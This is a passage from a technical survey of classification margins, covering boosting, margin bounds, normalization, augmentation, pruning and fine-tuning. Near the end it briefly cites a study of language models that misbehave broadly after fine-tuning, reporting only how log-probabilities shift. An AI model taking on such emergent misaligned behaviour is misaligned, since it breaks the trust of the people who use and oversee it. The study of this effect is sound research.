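Breiman had held the number of leaves fixed, but arc-gv chose deeper trees than AdaBoost. A deep tree bases some of its predictions on long chains of tests, which makes it more likely to overfit. Reyzin and Schapire also compared each tree's test error with its training error. The gap was larger for arc-gv on all five datasets, for example 4.1 percentage points against 3.5 on breast cancer. They concluded that arc-gv had achieved its margins by using more complex base classifiers, which is consistent with a bound that depends on both the margins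 and the complexity of the base classifiers.

The reply is plausible, but the evidence for it is uneven. On the digits 1 and 7, the two algorithms' trees had almost the same depth and the gaps were 2.0 and 1.9 points, yet arc-gv made nearly twice as many test errors.

Depth also has little effect on the complexity in the bound. A tree with 16 leaves can be arranged in about 9.7 million ways, only one of which has the minimum depth of 4. But most of ln|H| comes from the choice of tests. The digit images have 14 × 14 pixels with four brightness levels, which allows 588 yes-or-no tests, and each tree uses 15. Counting shapes, tests and leaf labels gives ln|H| ≈ 123, of which the shapes contribute 16. Restricting the trees to the shallowest shape would therefore reduce the bound's complexity term by only 7%, while arc-gv's minimum margins on the digits were 8% larger.

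Reyzin and Schapire then removed the difference in complexity by using decision stumps, which are trees with a single split. After 100 rounds, arc-gv had the larger minimum margin on three of the five datasets, but its average margin was much smaller on all five, ranging from 0.05 to 0.14, compared with 0.20 to 0.36 for AdaBoost. AdaBoost also had the lower test error on four datasets, so the algorithm with the larger average margin now made fewer errors on most of them. Still, the errors were close. On the digits 1 and 7, arc-gv had an average margin of 0.14 and a test error of 1.12%, while AdaBoost had an average margin of 0.36 and a test error of 1.10%.

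### The same trees with new weights

Reyzin and Schapire left open whether one could raise the whole margin distribution without changing the complexity of the base classifiers. Martinez and Gray (2019), in *On the Insufficiency of the Large Margins Theory in Explaining the Performance …*, did this by keeping AdaBoost's trees and changing only their weights in the vote. Their linear program looks for non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that make ξ as large as possible subject to

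new margin on example i ≥ old margin on example i + ξ, for every i.

If the best ξ is positive, every training margin grows by at least ξ, so the minimum, the mean and every percentile also grow.

On one dataset of credit applications, every margin grew by at least 0.030, but the test error rose from 11.1% to 14.4%. On the ionosphere data, every margin grew by at least 0.033 and the test error fell from 6.6% to 5.7%. Both test sets were small, so these changes amount to seven more errors among about 208 credit applications and one fewer among about 106 ionosphere examples.

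Martinez and Gray's results on 20 datasets are more informative. They used trees with four leaves and votes of 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 trees, which makes 80 comparisons. The new weights gave a lower test error in 12 comparisons and a higher one in 10. The other 58 were ties, including some in which the program could not improve the margins. So these increases in margin had hardly any systematic effect on test error. The program did make the votes smaller by giving most trees a weight of zero. In the credit example, it kept 94 of 500 trees.

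None of this contradicts the margin bounds, which are far above 1 for datasets of this size. The ionosphere example had about 245 training examples, and Martinez and Gray's way of counting trees gives ln|H| ≈ 26. Raising γ from 0.25 to 0.29 lowers the complexity term of the basic margin bound from 3.7 to 3.2. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the classifier's true error can rise or fall without violating the bound.

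### The mean and the spread

Arc-gv's poor results with stumps suggested that the minimum margin was the wrong quantity to maximize. Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues proposed the equilibrium margin in 2011. For each fraction q, they find the largest threshold with at most a fraction q of the training margins at or below it, and compute a bound from q and the threshold. The equilibrium margin is the threshold that gives the smallest bound. In their experiments, AdaBoost usually had a larger equilibrium margin and a lower test error than LP-AdaBoost, which maximizes the minimum margin by linear programming. But in the credit example of Martinez and Gray, the test error went up even though the equilibrium margin rose from 0.24 to 0.28 and the fraction of examples below it fell from 0.52 to 0.41.

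Gao and Zhou went further and proved a bound that includes the average margin and its variance. A short argument shows why these two numbers matter. Let μ be the mean margin on fresh data, which we assume is positive, and let M₂ be the mean of the squared margin. Setting all negative margins to zero can only raise the mean, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

μ ≤ √( M₂ · P(m > 0) ), and hence true error ≤ 1 − μ²/M₂.

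If λ is the standard deviation of the margins divided by their mean, the right side equals λ²/(1 + λ²). Doubling all scores leaves λ unchanged, as does any increase in the mean that raises the standard deviation in proportion. Reducing the standard deviation lowers the right side even if the mean stays the same.

For votes, we can estimate both quantities from the training set. The mean margin of a vote is a weighted average over base classifiers, and the mean squared margin is a weighted average over pairs of them, so a union bound over all base classifiers and all pairs covers every possible vote. The ten margins from −0.10 to 0.80 have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.26. With 1,000 base classifiers, a million examples and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.47. The ramp loss gave 0.23 for the same case because it uses the full margin distribution rather than just its mean and standard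 deviation.

Some boosting methods, such as MD-Boost, directly raise the average margin while reducing the margin variance. According to Martinez and Gray, MD-Boost beat AdaBoost on many standard datasets, although its margins were not larger across the whole distribution.

Lyu, Wang and Zhou (2018), in *Improving Generalization of Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Margin Distribution*, applied the idea to deep networks. The leading factor in their bound is

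(1 + λ) / (1 − λ),

multiplied by a measure of how strongly noise in one layer affects later ones. For the ten margins, λ is 0.87 and the factor is 14.7. Halving the spread would reduce it to 2.5. The loss in the bound charges 1 for any margin more than one standard deviation from the mean, in either direction. A margin of 0.80 therefore costs as much as one of −0.10.

Their bound was orders of magnitude smaller than the spectral bounds and followed the generalization gap during training. However, they rescaled the bound before comparing it with the gap, so the comparison shows that the two curves have a similar shape, not that the bound is tight. Their proof also assumes that the noise sensitivity measured on the training examples carries over to new ones, even though the weights were fitted to the training examples. Lyu and colleagues trained networks with a convex version of the loss and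 reported improvements, especially when training data were scarce.

### Wide networks and corrupted labels

Zhu, Huang and Yao looked for Breiman's effect in neural networks. They gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, about 4,500 of which would be wrong. They trained networks with five convolutional layers and varied the width of the layers by changing the number of channels. They divided the margins by an estimate of the product of the layers' spectral norms and tracked the distribution of these normalized margins during training.

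The 50-channel network had 92,610 parameters. Its test error reached a minimum after about ten epochs (passes through the training data) and then rose, while the training error kept falling toward zero. The small margins grew throughout, but the large margins grew for about ten epochs and then shrank as overfitting began. Zhu, Huang and Yao explain this as a trade-off in which a network of limited size can fit the remaining hard examples only by giving up some of its margin on the easy ones. A network with 100 channels behaved the same way.

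With 400 channels and about 5.8 million parameters, the trade-off disappeared. Normalized training margins improved across the whole distribution until the end of training, but the test error again reached a minimum early and then rose, so the margin distribution gave no sign of when overfitting began.

Whether a turning point appeared depended on both the dataset and the network. The 400-channel network had one on CIFAR-100. ResNet-18, with about 11 million parameters, had none on CIFAR-100 but had one on Mini-ImageNet, a harder dataset. The number of parameters alone therefore does not determine whether the margins will have a turning point that can serve as a warning.

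The margin bound allows the failure because it limits a sum. For normalized networks it reads

true error ≤ margin error at γ + C/γ + a small term,

where C is proportional to the Rademacher complexity of all normalized networks of the given architecture. C stays the same during training, so the bound falls whenever the margin error does. Suppose C/γ is 3 and the margin error falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The bound then falls from 3.4 to 3.1, and the test error may rise from 0.2 to 0.3 underneath it. To rule out such a rise, the bound would have to be accurate to within a few percentage points.

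Zhu, Huang and Yao attribute the failure to the size of C in wide networks. A more flexible network can also enlarge its margins on wrongly labelled images. This improves the training margin distribution as much as enlarging the margins on correctly labelled images would, but it moves the decision boundary in the wrong direction for new images.

Another of their experiments, with the same width and level of label noise, had a different outcome. They tracked the 95th-percentile margin in a 400-channel network whose test error had two minima during training. The reciprocal of this margin had minima at both places. So the largest margins can carry information about test error even in a network of this width, though the paper does not explain why they did so in this run and not in the other.

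The answer depends partly on how one normalizes the margins. Suppose a large margin grows by 20% during training. If the estimated norm product grows by 10%, the normalized margin rises by 9%, but if the product grows by 30%, it falls by 8%. Most of the experiments estimated the norm product with a quick upper bound based on the absolute values of the filter weights. This estimate was around 10¹⁹ for the 400-channel network, compared with about 10³ from power iteration, a more accurate method. Reportedly, the more accurate estimate can extend the range of widths at which margins predict overfitting, but the prediction still fails in sufficiently wide networks.

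The successes also depend on a choice made with hindsight. Zhu, Huang and Yao selected the threshold γ = 9.8 because the margin error there had the highest rank correlation with test error. The percentile they report also varies, from the 60th to the 95th. Someone without test labels would not know which threshold or percentile to watch.

### Enlarging input margins

The experiments so far compare margins that different algorithms or networks produced, but other researchers have built the margin into the training objective. *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning* (Guo and Zhang, 2021) surveys such methods for deep networks and concentrates on input margins. Ordinary training does not produce large input margins, since tiny changes to an image can alter a network's prediction. Linear networks trained on separable data do approach the largest possible margin. However, the remaining gap can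 shrink as slowly as 1/ln t after t steps, and in that case halving the gap requires squaring the number of steps.

A training method cannot compute the exact distance to the boundary of a deep network at every step. In 2018, Elsayed and co-authors replaced the network with its linear approximation around each training example. For a two-class score f(x), the nearest point where this approximation reaches zero lies at a distance of

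|f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖,

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the score with respect to the input. Their loss rewards a larger value of this ratio for correctly classified examples. If the score is 0.30 and the gradient has length 2, the estimated input margin is 0.15, compared with the guarantee of 0.006 in the earlier example with a Lipschitz constant of 50.

The estimate is much less pessimistic than the guarantee, but it can be wrong in either direction. For example, if a network is flat at the training example and steep just beyond it, the ratio is large although the boundary is close. A related method by Yan and co-authors repeats the approximation along the path to the boundary, which is more accurate but takes more computation.

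Adversarial training avoids the approximation by searching, for each training example, for a small change to the input that raises the loss as much as possible, then training the network on the changed input. If the network classifies an example correctly under every change of length up to ε, the input margin on that example is at least ε. Ding and co-authors penalize small margins directly. They use an attack to estimate the length of the shortest change that alters the prediction, and apply the penalty to each correctly classified example for which this length is below a chosen target.

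A classifier with a larger average input margin can make more errors. In one example, each input has two coordinates. The first is +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time, and the second is always 0.1 times the label. A classifier that uses only the second coordinate makes no errors and has an input margin of 0.1 everywhere. A classifier that uses only the first is wrong on 10% of inputs, but its average input margin is 0.8, counting the distance as negative where it errs.

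Adversarial training with input changes of length up to 0.3 favours the second classifier. The inputs (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have opposite labels and lie only 0.2 apart, so any classifier that stays correct on the more common input under all such changes must misclassify the rarer one, even when the rarer one is unchanged. In this example, no network architecture or amount of data can remove the conflict between robustness and accuracy, because it comes from the distance between the classes.

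When the classes lie farther apart, larger input margins need not reduce accuracy. Guo and Zhang report that one method that penalizes the derivatives of a network's scores with respect to its input improved test accuracy. They also describe the success of output-margin losses in face recognition. Some of these losses fix the length of the weight vectors and require an image's features to be closer to the correct person's weight vector than to any other person's, by a minimum difference in angle or cosine. The network therefore cannot meet the requirement just by scaling up those weights.

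### Larger margins for harder classes

In 2026, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues tested the class-specific thresholds described earlier on several networks. These thresholds are larger for classes with longer feature vectors. The researchers also added a penalty that draws images of the same class together in feature space, mainly when their squared distance exceeds the average for all classes.

The table shows their results on ImageNet. The hardest third consists of the classes with the lowest accuracy. The last three networks started from weights pretrained on other tasks with the CLIP or MAE method.

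| Network | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, new method | Hardest third, ordinary | Hardest third, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained from scratch | 71.7% | 74.2% | 52.6% | 55.9% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 75.2% | 76.9% | 56.4% | 59.6% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 75.6% | 77.1% | 57.0% | 59.8% |
| MAE vision transformer | 80.4% | 82.0% | 62.7% | 66.1% |

The hard classes gained more than the easy classes, which did not lose accuracy. The best of 14 existing methods that Zhu, Zhao and colleagues compared on CLIP ResNet-50 reached 76.1%.

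They tested the components separately on CIFAR-100, which bears more directly on whether larger margins help. Ordinary training of a 32-layer residual network gave 70.9% accuracy. A single larger threshold for all classes gave 70.6%, even after tuning. Class-specific thresholds gave 72.8%, the feature penalty alone gave 72.3%, and both together gave 73.9%.

The uniform threshold fails because of the scaling problem. It divides every score by the same number, and the network can cancel the division by multiplying its last-layer weights by that number. With class-specific thresholds, the divisor depends on each example's correct label, so no common rescaling of the weights can cancel it. The size of these thresholds still affects accuracy, which on CIFAR-100 was highest at an average threshold of about 2 and lower at smaller and larger values.

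## Why do margins shrink when training is changed?

Almost any change to training affects the margins, because they depend on the loss, the training examples, the features and the length of training. Margins can shrink because the scores are smaller, the classifier has to satisfy more constraints, it has fewer features, or the quantity the margins are divided by has grown. Some of these changes leave the bound on the true error unchanged, and some lower it.

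### The ratio test

Suppose a change to training multiplies every margin by *a* and the complexity R(F) by *b*. If we move the threshold from γ to *a*γ, the ratio of each margin to the threshold is unchanged, so the ramp risk stays the same. The complexity term 2R(F)/γ is multiplied by *b*/*a*, so the bound improves exactly when complexity falls by a larger factor than the margins do.

The table applies this to the ten margins from −0.10 to 0.80, with 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and the best threshold in each case.

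| Change | Complexity relative to margin | Best γ | Bound on true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Margins and complexity halved | 1 | 0.075 | 0.37 |
| Margins halved, complexity cut to a third | 2/3 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Margins halved, complexity unchanged | 2 | 0.10 | 0.49 |

Banburski, De La Torre and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution of Classification Margins*, use the same scaling to compare two trained ReLU networks with the same architecture. If both have the same ramp risk at the same γ, the one with the smaller product of layer norms has the smaller generalization bound.

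We can use the smaller complexity in the bound only if we fixed its class before seeing the data, or if the class is one of a list across which we split the failure probability δ. Margins also rarely shrink by one common factor, so we usually have to recompute the bound from the new margin distribution.

### Smaller scores

Larger scores keep lowering the cross-entropy loss even after the training error reaches zero, so the size of the raw margins depends on what stops the scores from growing.

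Take a linear classifier with weights s·u, where u has length 1, and suppose every training example lies at distance μ from the boundary on the correct side. Every output margin is sμ. Under the exponential loss e^(−sμ), gradient descent with very small steps raises s at the rate μe^(−sμ). Starting from s = 0, this gives

sμ = ln(1 + μ²t)

after training time t. For μ = 0.5, the margin is 5.5 at t = 1,000 and 7.8 at t = 10,000. Stopping at a tenth of the time costs 2.3 units of margin and changes no prediction.

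Fine-tuning can show a similar pattern. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) tracked how far an image classifier's scores moved from those of the original model. Accuracy on the training classes levelled off while the scores kept moving. On classes absent from training, accuracy changed only gradually, but the model's confidence became less reliable. The study did not measure margins.

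Weight decay limits the scale directly. With the logistic loss and a penalty of (ω/2)s², the best scale satisfies

μ / (1 + e^(sμ)) = ωs.

For μ = 0.5, raising ω from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers the margin from 4.1 to 2.3, while the distance to the boundary stays at 0.5. When the distances are unequal, weight decay can also rotate the boundary, but a drop in the raw margins alone is not evidence that it has. In the 2017 AlexNet experiments, weight decay did not visibly shift the normalized margins. Guo and Zhang likewise write that weight decay and dropout do not enlarge the input margins of nonlinear networks.

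Label smoothing gives the margin a finite target. In the definition that *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses, the correct label gets a target probability of 1 − α + α/K and each of the other K − 1 labels gets α/K. Cross-entropy against these targets is smallest when the softmax probabilities equal them. The logarithm of the ratio of two softmax probabilities is the difference between the two scores, so the best margin is

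ln( (1 − α + α/K) / (α/K) ) = ln( 1 + K(1 − α)/α ).

With 10 classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01, and the best margin is ln 91, or about 4.5. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) defines smoothing with targets of 1 − α and α/(K − 1) instead, which gives ln 81, or about 4.4.

The loss rises again beyond this point. If all nine wrong labels have the same score, the loss at margin m is

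ln(1 + 9e^(−m)) + 0.09m,

which is 0.50 at the best margin and 0.90 at m = 10. The second term is a linear charge on the margin. *The Devil is in the Margin* (2021) shows that label smoothing in general acts approximately as a linear penalty on the gaps between the highest score and the others.

### From large margins to equal margins

A finite target also changes which boundary is best. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, show that label smoothing and similar penalties make a linear classifier gather its margins around a common value m\*, instead of pushing the smallest one up. Near m\* the loss on one example is roughly proportional to (m − m\*)². Let λ again be the standard deviation of the margins divided by their mean. For a given direction of w, choosing the best length of w leaves an average loss proportional to

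λ² / (1 + λ²).

The best direction is therefore the one with the smallest relative spread. The same expression, computed on fresh data, is the bound on the true error that follows from the margins' mean and variance.

The strength of the penalty mainly affects the length of the weight vector. In a simulation with heavy-tailed noise, Beck and colleagues found that adding a small penalty abruptly changed the vector's direction. Strengthening the penalty after that changed the length a lot but the direction very little. Accuracy depends only on the direction, so it should also change little as the penalty gets stronger.

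In one of Beck and colleagues' models, smaller margins go with fewer errors. The first input coordinate always equals the label y, and the other d − 1 are Gaussian noise. With at least d examples, the only weight vectors that give all examples the same positive margin use the first coordinate alone, and such a classifier makes no errors. Maximizing the smallest margin finds such a classifier only if the noise alone cannot separate the sample, which takes about 2d examples. With fewer, putting weight on the noise raises the smallest training margin but makes the classifier worse on new data. With between d and 2d examples, the ratio test applied to the smallest margin would therefore pick the wrong classifier. They prove that a penalty on the scores halves the number of examples needed when d is large.

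Label smoothing can also reduce the slope of the scores, so the input margin need not shrink with the output margin. If the output margin falls from 9 to 4.5 and the slope halves, the estimated distance to the boundary stays the same. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) compared the gradients of linear classifiers on MNIST and found smaller differences between the labels' gradients after a form of label smoothing. The paper offers this as an explanation for better resistance to gradient-based attacks, but it is little evidence of resistance to other attacks.

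### More constraints

Adding training examples cannot raise the best achievable minimum margin. For any fixed classifier, the smallest margin over the enlarged set is at most the smallest margin over the original set. Because this inequality holds for every classifier, it still holds when each side is maximized over classifiers.

Worst-case shifts have an exact cost for linear classifiers. If an adversary may move x by any δx of length at most r, the margin of a classifier with ‖w‖ = 1 falls to

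min y·⟨w, x + δx⟩ = m − r,

because the most harmful shift points straight at the boundary. If the best minimum margin on the original examples is 0.5 and r is 0.1, the best minimum margin on the shifted ones is 0.4. But the same w achieves both, since subtracting r from every margin does not change which classifier is best. So a drop in the margin on augmented data can leave the margins on the original data untouched.

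We can replace m with m − r in the bound's ramp loss, which raises the ramp risk but does not change the complexity term. For the ten margins and r = 0.05, the bound rises from 0.37 to 0.47, but the guarantee is stronger because it now limits the probability of an error under any shift of length up to 0.05. Adding shifted copies does not increase n, because ten shifted versions of each of 10,000 images still come from only 10,000 independent draws.

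A lower upper limit on margins need not shrink the margins that training reaches, because ordinary training may stay far below the limit. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured input margins on 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, for residual networks with and without adversarial training. For each image, an optimizer searched for the nearest misclassified point, then for the nearest one in a perpendicular direction, and so on. Adversarial training increased the distances to the boundary and made the boundary flatter. It affected the distances much more than the choice of architecture did. The measured distances are upper bounds, because the optimizer may have missed a closer point.

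The effect of training on random noise is harder to predict. Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, studied classifiers that take a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. They measured error, not margins, and proved that training on noisy data can help or harm depending on the distribution. For example, suppose inputs are uniform on a line, with class 1 occupying an interval of length 0.2 and class 0 everything around it. If we add uniform noise of up to 0.25 in either direction, no noisy input has more than a 40% chance of coming from class 1, so the best classifier on the noisy data never predicts class 1. When several such intervals lie close together, noisy inputs near them are more likely to come from class 1, and noisy training can help. It helped in their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

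*How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations* (He, Williams and Harvey, 2026) found that stronger augmentation moves a network's hidden representations along smooth paths, and that different kinds of augmentation move them in different directions. The paper's distance measure doesn't depend on overall scale, so it can't be used to determine whether the margins grew or shrank.

### How much augmentation guarantees a margin?

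A training method that only tries to classify every example correctly may return a boundary that touches a training point. In *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019) asked how many points must be added to prevent this. They measured the smallest distance from the original examples to the boundary, and took the worst case over all linear classifiers that fit both the original and the added points.

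In d dimensions, a positive worst-case margin requires at least d + 1 added points. If d + 1 points are in the right places, the worst-case margin equals the best possible margin γ\*, but placing them requires already knowing the best boundary. If every added point must lie within a fixed distance of an original one, some datasets need at least as many added points as original ones.

Random shifts are far less efficient. If all shifts have length r and there are N added points in total, then with probability at least 1 − δ the worst-case margin is at most

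r · √( (2 ln N + 2 ln(1/δ)) / d ).

For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, a million shifted points give a worst-case margin of at most 0.10r at 95% confidence. Raising this limit to r/2 would take about 10¹⁶⁵ points.

Longer shifts avoid this problem. In high dimensions, a random shift of length r is nearly parallel to any given boundary and moves a point toward or away from it by only about r/√d, where d is the dimension. The shifts can therefore be much longer than γ\* without carrying points across the best boundary. For 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions, the theorem of Rajput and colleagues guarantees a margin of about 0.18γ\* when r is about 9.8 times γ\* and each example is shifted d² times, which makes 9.4 million copies of each. Rajput and colleagues leave open whether so many copies are necessary. If the shifts are too long, the classes can stop being linearly separable.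 With two examples, very probably no linear classifier fits the augmented data when one example has at least 16d copies and r is above about 15√d·γ\*.

Similar limits hold for nonlinear classifiers that give one label to every point between nearby examples of the same class. For these classifiers, some datasets of n examples need at least n(d + 1) bounded shifts for a positive margin.

These guarantees are for the worst classifier that fits the data. Gradient descent on cross-entropy already tends toward larger margins in the linear case, so it may need much less augmentation. The results explain how augmentation can raise the margin of the classifier that training returns, even though it can't raise the largest possible margin.

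### Fewer usable features

Removing input features restricts a linear classifier to weight vectors that are zero on those features. The best minimum margin over this smaller set can't exceed the best over the full space. The same holds for restricting the weight vector to any other subspace.

Take inputs

x = (0.3y, 0.4y, ±10),

where the last sign is independent of the label y and both signs occur with both labels. The smallest margin of w is 0.3w₁ + 0.4w₂ − 10|w₃|. The best unit vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0), with a margin of 0.5. The data radius, which is the length of the longest input, enters the complexity term 2·radius/(γ√n). The table uses the best margin as γ and 10,000 examples.

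| Coordinates kept | Best margin | Data radius | Complexity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.5 | 10.01 | 0.40 |
| First and third | 0.3 | 10.00 | 0.67 |
| First and second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| First only | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.02 |

Removing the second coordinate cuts the margin from 0.5 to 0.3 and worsens the bound. Removing the third leaves the margin at 0.5 and shrinks the radius by a factor of 20. Removing both cuts the margin by 40% but still makes the complexity term 20 times smaller.

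If we decide which features to drop after looking at the data, the linear bound has to cover every subset we could have chosen. With 1,000 features there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, and covering them all raises the last term of the bound from 0.012 to 0.19 for 10,000 examples.

A feature can supply most of the margin and still be one that the classifier should not rely on. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) shows that the maximum-margin classifier favours directions in which the data vary strongly, because a small weight there produces a large margin. Suppose that a watermark contributes 2y to every training image and the object contributes 0.1y. The maximum-margin weights are proportional to (2, 0.1), so the watermark supplies 400 times as much of the margin as the object does. Without the watermark, the best margin falls from 2.0 to 0.1. The data radius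 falls by the same factor, so the complexity term does not change. But if new images carry watermarks at random, the original classifier is wrong half the time, while the classifier trained without the watermark is always right. The margin bound does not reflect this difference because it assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the training images.

Networks rely on such shortcuts only partly because they prefer large margins. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analysed linear networks and found that the preference for shortcuts persisted when they controlled the margin. Their experiments extended the findings to a two-layer ReLU network and a ResNet-18.

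### A faster-growing normalizer

A normalized margin falls when the norms grow faster than the raw margin. In a deep network, small increases in each layer's norm can cause this. If the spectral norm of each of 18 layers grows by 3%, the product of the norms grows by 70%, so the normalized margin falls even if the raw margin rises by 50%.

A normalized margin can shrink without the decision boundary moving closer to the example. Suppose a layer multiplies its two inputs by 2 and 1, and training changes these factors to 2.5 and 3. At the input (1, 0), the first unit's output rises by 25%, while the layer's spectral norm rises by 50%, from 2 to 3. If the next layer adds the two outputs, the score changes from 2x₁ + x₂ to 2.5x₁ + 3x₂, and the distance from (1, 0) to the boundary falls from 0.89 to 0.64. If the next layer ignores the second output, the boundary doesn't move. In both cases, the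 margin divided by this layer's norm falls by 17%, and the complexity term rises accordingly. So when large normalized margins fall during overfitting, as in the experiments of Zhu, Huang and Yao, one should check the raw margins and the norms separately before concluding that examples have moved toward the boundary.

The choice of normalizer can even determine whether training appears to increase or reduce separation. *Towards Robust Version Identification in the Wild* (2026) fine-tuned a model that recognises different recordings of the same song, and measured distances between the vectors that represent the recordings. This is a measure of class separation, not a margin, but the arithmetic is the same. On one dataset, fine-tuning shrank both the average distance between songs and the average distance between versions of one song. The distance between versions shrank more, so the ratio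 of between-song to within-song distance rose from 2.78 to 3.23. When every vector was first scaled to the same length, fine-tuning lowered the ratio from 3.43 to 3.21. Fine-tuning also made retrieval with the rescaled vectors worse on this dataset, consistent with the lower ratio.

### Batch normalization and uniform margins

Batch normalization rescales the outputs of a layer by their spread over a batch of training examples. For a linear classifier on centred inputs, with the whole training set as the batch, the score is

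f(x) = s·⟨w, x⟩ / √( average of ⟨w, xᵢ⟩² ),

where training adjusts both s and w. Let qᵢ be the margin on example i divided by s. The average of qᵢ² is then 1 for every w, so the average of qᵢ is at most 1. It equals 1 only if all the qᵢ are equal. Since the logistic loss is convex and decreasing, its average satisfies

average of ln(1 + e^(−s·qᵢ)) ≥ ln(1 + e^(−s))

for every s > 0, again with equality only when all the qᵢ are 1. The best w therefore gives every training example the same margin, if such a w exists.

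A w with equal margins on all training examples almost always exists when there are at least as many input dimensions as examples. In *The Implicit Bias of Batch Normalization in Linear Models*, Cao, Zou and colleagues (2023) prove that gradient descent with batch normalization converges to such a w, given a small starting point and small steps. The average squared difference between margins shrinks as e^(−c ln² t), faster than any fixed power of 1/t. Without batch normalization, the classifier approaches the maximum-margin solution only at a rate of 1/ln t.

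Whether these margins are small depends on what they are divided by. For example, if the inputs are y·(1, 0) and y·(3, 1), each occurring with both labels y = ±1, the weights (1, 0) give margins of 1 and 3, and the weights (1, −2) give margins of 1 and 1.

| Weights | Smallest margin divided by ‖w‖ | Smallest margin divided by the root mean square score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.45 |
| (1, −2) | 0.45 | 1 |

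Training with batch normalization leads to the weights (1, −2). Their smallest margin is the largest possible under the normalization that training applies, but less than half of the largest possible when measured as distance to the boundary. The standard linear bound uses ‖w‖, so it gives a better guarantee for the weights (1, 0).

Neither equalizing the margins nor maximizing the smallest one always gives lower error on new data. Cao and colleagues also showed that in a simple linear convolutional network, batch normalization equalizes the margins of all image patches as well as those of whole images. They constructed two learning problems in which this equal-margin classifier has a lower test error than the maximum-margin classifier. Both results concern linear models, but Banburski and colleagues also saw margin distributions flatten in trained ReLU networks that used both batch normalization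 and weight decay.

### Pruning

Pruning removes weights or whole units from a trained network. The pruned network belongs to a smaller class, as with feature removal, and the scale of its scores can change too.

In *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation*, Zhou (2026) pruned a network that predicts collisions from dashboard video. When Zhou kept only the more important half of the units in the feed-forward layers, the network scored a clip that ended in a collision or near-collision above a harmless one in 75% of pairs, compared with 53% when a random half was kept. Pruning changed the calibration of the scores (how well they work as probabilities) before their ranking collapsed. Zhou did not measure margins, but shrinking all the scores by a common factor would also change the probabilities without changing the ranking.

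Certified accuracy gives more information about the input margin. It is the share of test examples that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no input change up to a given size alters the prediction. Each certified example therefore has an input margin of at least that size. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) compared a standard certified training method with one that also trains pruned versions of the network.

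| Training | Measure | Unpruned | 50% pruned | 70% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accuracy | 51.7% | 50.0% | 47.2% |
| Standard | Certified accuracy | 34.5% | 31.7% | 28.9% |
| Pruning-aware | Accuracy | 52.0% | 52.2% | 51.9% |
| Pruning-aware | Certified accuracy | 34.8% | 34.7% | 32.5% |

With standard training, the verifier certified 67% of correctly classified examples before pruning and 61% after removing 70% of the weights. So some input margins probably shrank even where the prediction stayed correct, but certified accuracy can also fall because the proofs become harder. Preparing the network for pruning avoided most of the drop.

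Other experiments found the opposite. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) cites earlier work in which some supervised networks with about 96% of their weights removed were more accurate under attack than the originals. The effect of pruning on input margins therefore varies.

If pruning changes no score by more than τ, it changes no margin by more than 2τ. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) verifies the smaller pruned network and uses a bound of this type to transfer the guarantee to the original. For example, if the pruned network has a margin of at least 0.5 under every allowed input change and τ is 0.1, the original has a margin of at least 0.3.

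### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can raise margin-like quantities without changing accuracy. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) added a loss that concentrates a network's sensitivity near the decision boundary and reduces it elsewhere. The median of a linearized robustness measure rose from 0.95 to 2.18, while test accuracy stayed at 96.96%.

In language models, each possible next token is a label, and fine-tuning also changes the gaps between the scores of wrong tokens. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score of a wrong token i is its probability pᵢ. If gradient descent could adjust each score separately, it would lower that score at the rate pᵢ. The score of the more probable of two wrong tokens i and j would fall faster, so the gap between them would close at the rate pᵢ − pⱼ and the model would gradually lose its preference between them. In a real network the scores share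 weights, so a gap may also widen.

In *Beyond Distribution Matching*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added a penalty against this contraction. At each position, they took the ten wrong tokens that the original model scored highest and penalized any pair whose gap fell below its original size. They fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base on general instruction data. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, the original model solved 48.1% of problems on a single attempt. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered this to 28.0%, while fine-tuning with the penalty raised it to 54.6%. The average score on code generation was 58.9% originally, 56.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 69.5% with the penalty.

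Here, models that lost the gaps also lost ability, and the penalized models did better than ordinarily fine-tuned ones for all three random seeds. However, preserving the gaps more strongly did not always improve the scores. The ordinary margin, which compares the correct token with the highest-scoring incorrect token, does not include these gaps.

The margin between two continuations of a text is the difference between their log-probabilities, so a change in either one can move it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies models that misbehave broadly after fine-tuning, and compares the log-probabilities of an aligned continuation and a rival before and after fine-tuning. The aligned continuation became more likely in every fine-tuning condition, with average log-probability gains of 62 to 84. If the margin in these models shifted toward the rival,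 the rival must therefore have gained even more.

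## What do measured margins predict about real networks?

Margins can be useful even when the bounds built on them are far above 1. To test how useful, researchers train many networks, measure their margins on the training images, and check how well the margins predict which networks generalize. The results depend on the layer and directions in which the margins are measured, and on which networks are compared.
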